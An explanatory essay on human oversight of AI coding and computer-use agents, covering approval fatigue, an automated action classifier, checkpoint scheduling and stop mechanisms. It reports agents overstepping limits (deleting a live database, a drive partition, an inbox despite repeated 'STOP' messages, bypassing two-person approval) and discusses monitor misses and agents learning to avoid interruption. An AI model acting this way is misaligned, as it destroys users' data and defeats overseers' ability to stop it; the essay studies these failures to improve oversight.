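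Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain enough information for the user to tell whether the action is harmful. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command for deleting old build files and compiling a program again. What it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file, so a user who sees only the command can't tell what it will remove. In one project it removes only files that the computer can recreate, while in another it removes the source code and its history.

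### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of whether people refuse dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

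Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that decides whether each action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused a command that it allowed. The remaining cases follow from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
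|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise as harmful too.

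The 89% must also be weighed against false alarms, but Anthropic did not report what share of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the testers' sessions. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

### Would people do better with their own work?

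The sample is too large for chance to explain the low refusal rate, but the testers had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer who saw a command about to delete their own project might well react differently. On the other hand, people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the approval prompts it wanted to replace. If it had designed the classifier to block the kinds of dangerous commands used in the experiment, 89% would overstate how often the classifier catches dangerous commands in general. In a blog post about the results, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of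 the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment.

The closest independent test, Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people a very different job. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

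One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action the agent proposed. They refused 60% of the requests that went too far and only about 6% of the necessary ones. The requests counted as going too far included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many people would probably welcome. Excluding that call, they refused 68% of the requests that went too far.

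People can therefore do much better than 13.6%, at least under favourable conditions. Yan described each action in plain language, sessions took about 11 minutes, and people should have refused more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones while trying to get programming work done. But even in Yan's easier test, people allowed 40% of the actions nobody had asked for.

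### Is approval fatigue to blame?

Anthropic attributes missed dangerous commands to approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to them. In its experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not change. The drop resembles the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long monitoring tasks. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track the same person over time.

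That makes it possible for refusals to fall without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and refuse 20% of dangerous commands, however long they have been working. The other 20% click quickly and refuse 5%. Early in the session, the group as a whole refuses

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

If only testers who click quickly get through 50 prompts before the session ends, the refusal rate after that point is 5%. Anthropic could rule out this possibility by randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous command after, for example, five or 50 prompts, and counting those who never got that far. Its article doesn't mention doing this.

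Some real fatigue still seems likely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research on browser warnings and security dialogues in which people paid less attention to messages they had seen repeatedly. They also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and concluded that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

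Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the low refusal rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their usual work, or may not have understood the command.

Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment either. A second group answered only ten prompts, because an AI model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group allowed 46% of the excessive requests, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Fewer prompts may not have helped because 18 are too few to tire anyone. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then allowed 67% of the excessive requests they were asked about. The 67% is hard to compare with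 the other figures because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests, and because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

Many developers seem to treat approvals as a formality. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%).

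Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code approved some risky kinds of action, including destructive commands, less casually. The survey can't show whether inspecting changes made them more careful or whether careful people are more likely to inspect changes.

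Prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt gave the user too little information. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 43% of those active in the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which effectively lets it do almost anything.

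### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Neither an approval rate nor an interruption rate measures how many dangerous actions people catch. Suppose two users each refuse 30 of 1,000 requests, and five of the 1,000 are dangerous. Both have approved 97%, but one may have refused all five dangerous actions and the other none. Anthropic suggests that many users must be clicking by reflex for the approval rate to be this high, which may be true.

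Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent studies the task and proposes what to do before it edits the code. A user who rejects a plan can keep planning and tell the agent what to change, so many of these rejections are probably requests for a revision.

Plans may also need changing more often than commands need refusing. A request leaves a lot open, so the first plan can easily differ from what the user had in mind, whereas most commands within an agreed plan are routine. If 40% of plans needed a change and 3% of commands were unwanted, someone who checked both with the same care would change plans and refuse commands at roughly the rates Anthropic observed.

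Still, there are good reasons to expect people to check plans more carefully. A plan is written in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks abstract plans and displays of file changes among the most informative things a person can approve, and a raw one-line command, which is what most approval prompts show, as the least informative. Users also see the plan before the agent has built anything, when it is still easy to change, and those who choose planning mode presumably want to discuss the approach.

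A developer who asks for pagination could reject a plan for infinite scroll without understanding the commands that would build it. They might also miss a dangerous step in the plan, or approve a sensible plan that the agent then carries out badly. Anthropic planted its dangerous request in a prompt to approve a command, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have caught it in a plan.

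### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It then extended the default to terminal sessions on every plan, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it that a bad action is fine. It also doesn't see the web pages or most of the files the agent reads, where an attacker could hide instructions. In the version Anthropic described in March, a fast filter flagged anything doubtful, and a slower check then reasoned about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking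 the user.

That version let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it doesn't check file edits inside the project.

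Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

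At the rates in the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. Agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. They may attempt more, since people can leave them running for longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That figure measures the time between interruptions, not total work, so we can't use it to estimate how many more dangerous commands agents attempt.

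The change could be worse for someone who reads every request. Anthropic said this in March, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Few of its testers seem to have read requests that carefully.

The classifier also looks for dangerous actions, while the problem users have most often is that the agent misunderstands what they want. It shouldn't block infinite scroll, because building the wrong feature isn't dangerous, and ordinary edits inside the project folder don't reach the classifier. With manual approval, the developer would at least have seen each edit before it took effect, and might have noticed the word "scroll". Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, which removes another chance to catch the misunderstanding. People don't seem to have made up for this by interrupting more, since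 Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate was fairly stable in the first weeks after the change.

More of the checking therefore has to happen after the work is finished, when people may also become less strict. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share they approved rose from 28% to 42%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

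Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, because reviewers who find fewer faults approve more and comment less. The study did not directly measure the code's quality. Even at the end, these reviewers withheld approval in 58% of their reviews, while Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts.

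## When should a long task pause for human review?

People who must approve every action tend to do so without checking carefully, while someone who reviews only finished work may find that most of it rests on an early mistake. A checkpoint is a compromise in which the agent works alone up to a planned point, then pauses so that the overseer can review its work. The agent can pause on a schedule, before a risky action, or when it is unsure how to proceed.

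### How often should scheduled reviews happen?

People who run long calculations on large computers have a similar problem. They regularly save the state of the calculation so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save, but saving too often wastes time. In *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013) rederive Young's formula, the standard way to choose how often to save. Much the same reasoning applies to choosing how often to review an agent's work.

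Suppose the overseer reviews the work every *T* hours, each review costs *c* hours, and the agent makes λ errors per hour on average. The agent has to redo everything it did after an error. Since an error is equally likely at any moment, the agent works for half an interval on average before the next review reveals it. The hourly cost of reviews and lost work is therefore

*c*/*T* + λ*T*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

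*T* = √(2*c*/λ)

If a review takes five minutes and the agent makes one error every eight hours, the best interval between reviews is about 69 minutes. Reviews and lost work then take up about nine minutes per hour.

The overseer needs only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the chosen interval between reviews will be twice as long as it should be, but the combined loss from reviews and errors will be only 25% above the minimum.

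The best interval depends more on how the overseer values time. The formula weights a minute of the overseer's time and a minute of the agent's work equally. If the agent's minute is worth only a quarter as much, the best interval doubles to about 2 hours 20 minutes.

The formula also assumes that the overseer can find the error and keep all the work before it. If they have to go back to the last reviewed version, each error means redoing a whole interval of work, and the best interval falls to 49 minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) considers computer errors that stay hidden until a later check, and suggests a binary search through saved versions to find the last good one. An agent can save versions far more often than anyone reviews them, so this kind of search may save much of the work.

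Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a similar rule for language models in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. Their forecasts identified the best interval at every level of checking effort they tried. But a program did the checking, so the results don't account for human reviewers getting bored.

### What if the overseer misses errors?

Suppose each review catches an existing error with probability *q*. An error that survives one review continues for another whole interval before the next. It takes 1/*q* reviews on average to catch it, and the first comes after half an interval, so the average loss is *T*(1/*q* − 1/2). The best interval becomes

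*T* = √(*c*/(λ(1/*q* − 1/2)))

If each review catches the error only half the time, the best interval between reviews falls from 69 minutes to 40. Even at that interval, the total time lost rises to 15 minutes per hour.

However, the catch rate may depend on how often the overseer reviews. Most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and people who expect the next review to be uneventful may read it less carefully. With a catch rate of 50%, shortening the interval from 69 to 40 minutes reduces the time lost from 17.3 to 15 minutes per hour. If the extra reviews lower the catch rate to 40%, the time lost rises to 17.5 minutes per hour, which cancels the benefit. An overseer who then put 40% into the formula would shorten the interval again, to 35 minutes, and might become even less attentive.

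More frequent reviews could also raise the catch rate, because reviewers have less to read each time. Nobody seems to have measured how the time between reviews affects the catch rate when people review an agent's work, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

*Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models a reviewer who can catch more errors by spending longer on each piece of work, but doing so keeps other work waiting. A reviewer with a long queue then has reason to check each piece less thoroughly. When one person supervises several agents, *c* and *q* therefore both depend on how busy that person is.

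### Should reviews come early?

The formula spaces reviews evenly because it assumes they all take the same effort. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) instead assumes that the reviewer rereads all the work so far, so later reviews take more effort. It proves that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should then stay the same or grow as the work proceeds.

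In one test of review timing, an agent built ten web pages in ten steps each. The average quality score, out of 10, was 7.7 with reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6, and 7.6 with reviews after steps 2, 5 and 8. It was 6.6 with three reviews near the end and 4.4 with no reviews. The difference between the first two schedules could easily be due to chance. In a second test, on sections of scientific papers, all the schedules with three reviews scored about the same, and clearly better than no review. AI models played the reviewers and judged the results, so these tests can't show whether people would have caught the same problems.

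Early reviews are also useful because an agent that has misunderstood the goal may waste all its later work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. In one set of short tasks, agents that never received the missing goal still succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as when agents had it from the start. Supplying it 30% of the way through raised it to only 50%, and supplying it 70% of the way through no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually.

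The paper concludes that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, but its results on software repair don't support such a general rule. In those tasks, agents succeeded in 46% of cases without the missing goal, 86% when they received it early, and 71% when they received it 90% of the way through. Each comparison rests on only about 20 combinations of task and model. Confirming the goal early, for instance by reviewing the agent's plan, still makes sense because it takes little effort.

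A single early review isn't enough, because some questions arise only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions in the instructions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of these problems when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could see only the task description.

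### A test of intermediate checks

*When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, tested scheduled checks with people. The researchers first watched eight people use three real agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end.

Most participants followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

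*When Should Users Check?* turns this cycle into a scheduling model. Each step has some probability of being correct, and once one step is wrong, all later steps count as wrong. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time to diagnose errors and redo steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total.

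With this approach, the timing of checkpoints depends on the risk of error rather than on elapsed time. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the model placed more checks around those steps. When every step was 99% reliable, it placed only one check, at the end, even though about 15% of such runs would contain an error.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task in two versions, one with the model's intermediate checks and one with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point in both. With intermediate checks, average completion time was 13.54% lower (229 seconds, down from 265), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, since people only had to consider the latest steps.

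Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The time comparison seems to include only runs with a mistake. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller, and it might disappear with more reliable agents.

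Participants were also sitting at the screen when the agent paused. The agent was working for 78% of the completion time, which a real overseer might have spent on something else. If the overseer is away for two hours when the agent reaches a checkpoint, the wait could take far longer than the review. The scheduling model also assumes that people catch every error they check for, but in the earlier observations, people missed an error in five of 40 runs.

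### Pausing before a risky action

Both scheduling models assume that the agent can redo work that has gone wrong. If it deletes customer records without a backup, a review 40 minutes later comes too late, so the overseer has to review irreversible actions beforehand. The pause is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a deletion has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong deletion would cost $50,000. A review that catches half of these mistakes saves $25 on average, which easily pays for five minutes of most people's time. An edit that has a 5% chance of being wrong and would cost $5 to fix isn't worth a pause, even though it is 50 times as likely to be wrong.

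Pauses might be rare if agents stopped only before irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by software built on its models, and only 0.8%, or about 1 in 125, appeared irreversible. But the rate varies widely between agents. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every time it sends a reply, so its overseer would still have to approve almost everything that matters.

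The agent, or a program that monitors it, also has to recognise the risky action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a mouse click that looks trivial can confirm a destructive operation. A rule based only on the type of action would either miss that click or stop the agent at every click.

*When Should Users Check?* proposes mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, but leaves them for future research. No published experiment seems to compare risk-based checkpoints with scheduled ones. A risk-based rule would miss many ordinary misunderstandings, as Claude Code's classifier does.

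### Pausing when the agent is unsure

The agent can also decide when to ask for help. Like a car's takeover request, this works only if the system first detects the problem.

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns by the reason the agent stopped. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for passwords or other access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%.

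The agent often stops, but these figures don't measure whether it stops at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks.

*Knowing When to Stop*, a software repair study published in October 2026, suggests that many agents keep working when they should stop. When only outside help could remove an obstacle, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs. Only about 20% stopped within ten steps of that point without a special tool for handing over the task, compared with about 46% with the tool.

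Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed over in only 20% of these runs. Chen and colleagues then added a simple program that watched for telltale combinations of errors and reminded the model to consider whether it could still make progress. In a new set of tasks, this raised the share of runs with a handover from 16% to 43% and the share of successful repairs after the researchers removed the obstacle from 8% to 22%. Success on tasks without obstacles hardly changed.

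Anthropic's data and these tests are consistent. Asking a user to choose between two approaches is different from admitting that a task is impossible without help, and an agent may be good at one and bad at the other. The tests also covered mostly other companies' models, and the only Claude model tested was the small Haiku 4.5.

Agents can also stop too soon. In ten runs with the tool, agents handed over because of a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had tried again. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64% when it had the tool.

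### Missed and needless questions

An agent that asks about everything will never miss a necessary question, so a fair test has to count both missed questions and needless ones. Trinh and colleagues counted both in April 2026. In October, so did *CONTRA* (2026), which describes a method for finding useful questions before writing code.

| Test | Model | Share of important gaps the agent asked about | Share of questions that were useful |
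|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, software | GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% |
| *CONTRA*, writing code | GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% |

The tests define an important gap differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, in every row the agent failed to ask about a large share of the gaps. The method in *CONTRA* raised the share of gaps GPT-5.5 asked about from 15% to 37%, but the share of its questions that were useful fell from 59% to 50%.

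Overlooking even one piece of missing information can ruin a task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the software tasks by Trinh and colleagues when it had all the information and 9% when it had to ask for what was missing.

Trinh and colleagues combine the two shares into a single score that weights them equally, but a needless question and a missed one rarely do equal harm. If a question takes two minutes to answer and a wrong guess wastes an hour, asking is worthwhile as long as more than one question in 30 prevents a wrong guess. By that standard, Claude's many needless questions on software tasks matter much less than the necessary ones it failed to ask. The comparison changes if the agent has to wait hours for each answer, or if it asks so many pointless questions that the overseer starts answering without reading.

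Newer models also ask many unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases when the user had asked to review first, but in 16% when the user had told them to act.

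Scheduled reviews can reduce separate interruptions, because an agent can sometimes hold a question until the next review. Aupy and colleagues studied when a computer should respond to warnings of a possible crash. Their best policy is to ignore warnings soon after a save and respond to later ones, when there is more unsaved work to lose. An agent, by contrast, has more reason to ask a question soon after a review, because a wrong guess then would go uncorrected for longer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent's guess is wrong. If the next review is an hour away, the expected waste is 18 minutes, so a two-minute question is worthwhile. If the review is five minutes away, the expected waste is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should note the question and continue, provided that it can undo the next steps.

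*FastHarness* (2026), a system for scheduling reviews of a robot's actions, already combines several triggers. It calls for a review at the start of a task, after a warning or a sign of uncertainty, near the site of an earlier error, and at intervals that depend on the robot's record. It estimates reliability cautiously, counting eight successes in eight reviews as only 68%. It also reviews some actions at random. The reviewer need not be a person, but random reviews would also help a human overseer, because they can reveal errors that the schedule and the agent's signs of uncertainty would miss.

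## What makes an agent stop when it is told to?

An overseer who notices a problem between planned reviews has to interrupt the agent, and that helps only if the agent stops before it does harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 published incidents in which AI agents failed the people who used or encountered them. In some incidents nobody had time to intervene, and in others someone tried to stop the agent but couldn't.

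### What the incident reports can tell us

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They checked 950 candidates against the news reports they were based on and dropped 255, about half of them because the report did not concern an AI agent in actual use. A random sample of 280 records outside the search results contained 23 that belonged in the analysis. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

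The incidents also differed in how much autonomy the system had. In 453, the user took part in everything the system did, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched.

In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect, and the agent had high autonomy in 54 of them. In another 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the agent or hand the matter to a person failed, but only 17 of these involved high autonomy. Most of the other 25 were a different kind of incident, such as the companion chatbot Replika continuing to make sexual advances after users rejected them.

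These are counts of reported cases, so they don't show how often attempts to stop an agent fail. Successful stops don't make the news, and the 17 failures could come from a few hundred attempts or many millions. Journalists also prefer severe cases, and companies rarely publish the ones they catch internally. Still, it makes sense that most of the 60 cases involve high autonomy, because an agent that works alone can finish something harmful before it next consults anyone.

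### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, guessing that this would affect only the test copy. The deletion erased the database and the backups attached to the volume in about nine seconds.

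The deletion needed only one request to Railway, and stopping the agent after it sent that request would have changed nothing. Most drivers can grab a steering wheel in less than nine seconds, but a faster overseer would not have helped much here. Someone had to step in before the request, and neither Cursor nor Railway asked for confirmation.

Abdelwahab describes the incident from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

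PocketOS got its data back because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib reports about 30 hours of chaos, but Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing from PocketOS's founder. Much of the 30 hours therefore seems to have passed before the right person knew about the problem.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction to wait.

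The agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the exchange that followed. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

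Yue had noticed the problem, judged it correctly and decided to intervene within about a minute. Her messages probably failed because the software passed them to the model as more text to process. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, a message sent during a run normally steers the agent "at the next model boundary", meaning the next time the model selects an action. If the agent has started one long deletion loop, that may not happen until the loop has finished. Users can choose a setting that makes a new message abort the run instead. The default may have been different in February.

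A software change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, then added "stop openclaw" and similar phrases to those that end a run. InstantClaw's *OpenClaw v2026.2.24 Update* lists the change under that version, whose number suggests it was released the day after Goldman's article. The added phrases probably help, but no list can include everything an alarmed person might type.

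### Getting the stop signal through

A stop command should therefore have its own channel, so that the program running the agent receives it and ends the run regardless of how the model interprets it. Some products already separate stop commands from other messages. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* for the agent Hermes lists one command that stops background processes, another that adds a note to the current run, and a third that saves a message for the next turn. Users still have to know what each command does, and an overseer who is away from the computer needs a stop command that works from a phone.

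Limits on what an agent may do have the same weakness if they exist only as text. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted the company's live database anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is one request among others that the agent has to weigh. An access token without permission to delete is a firmer limit. But permissions can also fail if the agent has too many. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems.

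Stopping an agent also requires stopping anything it has set in motion, such as other agents, background programs or messages queued for later. In OpenClaw, the /stop command ends the current run, clears queued follow-ups and stops any subordinate agents. If 20 subordinate agents had to receive the signal separately, and each had an independent 99% chance of stopping, all 20 would stop only 82% of the time. It may be safer to cut off something they all need, such as access to the email account.

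Shutting down an agent will not stop some of the actions it has already started. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Shutting the software down did not recall the technicians who had already left, so a complete halt would also have required a way to contact them.

### What should happen after a stop?

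Stopping immediately is not always safest. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and noted that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step. Suppose an agent is moving files to a new disk. If it copies each file before deleting the original, the overseer can stop it at any moment without losing anything. If it deletes the original first, stopping it between the two steps destroys the file. The agent needs a safe state that it can reach quickly from any point in the task, and designers can often provide one by ordering the steps correctly. But an agent should not be allowed to finish its current step if that step is a loop that deletes the user's whole inbox.

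The overseer also needs a way to undo what the agent did before it stopped. Google's agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Wang and colleagues argue that designers can't simply add an undo button afterwards, because undoing an action depends on what the action left intact. In practice, this means keeping backups the agent can't access and replacing deletion with a less destructive step. Abdelwahab describes how Railway schedules a volume for later deletion instead of erasing it at once.

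A delay of this kind cannot undo an action that affects someone else immediately, so such actions need approval beforehand. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had gone. Another agent, testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and reported that it could not restore their place.

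If the agent asks for approval and nobody answers, it needs a safe default. For an irreversible action, silence should normally count as a refusal. Railway's "staged changes" work this way, since they take effect only when a person deploys them. A delayed deletion does the opposite and goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Waiting can also do harm, for example if the agent has taken a website offline to repair it. In that case the safe default might be to restore the last working version and then wait.

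### Would an agent learn to avoid interruptions?

These controls could still fail if the agent worked against them. Interruptibility usually means that people can stop a system promptly, at any point, and leave it in a safe state. Machine learning theorists use the word more narrowly. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, defines it as the requirement that an agent not learn from one interruption to avoid the next.

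The best-known treatment is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a robot that learns from rewards. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the boxes outdoors. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead.

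Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and not as part of the task. At each step, the robot follows a special "interruption policy", such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, with probability

θ × *I*

and its ordinary policy the rest of the time. Here *I* is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and θ is a limit that rises towards 1 as the robot learns. The robot is safely interruptible if it still ends up learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

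Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

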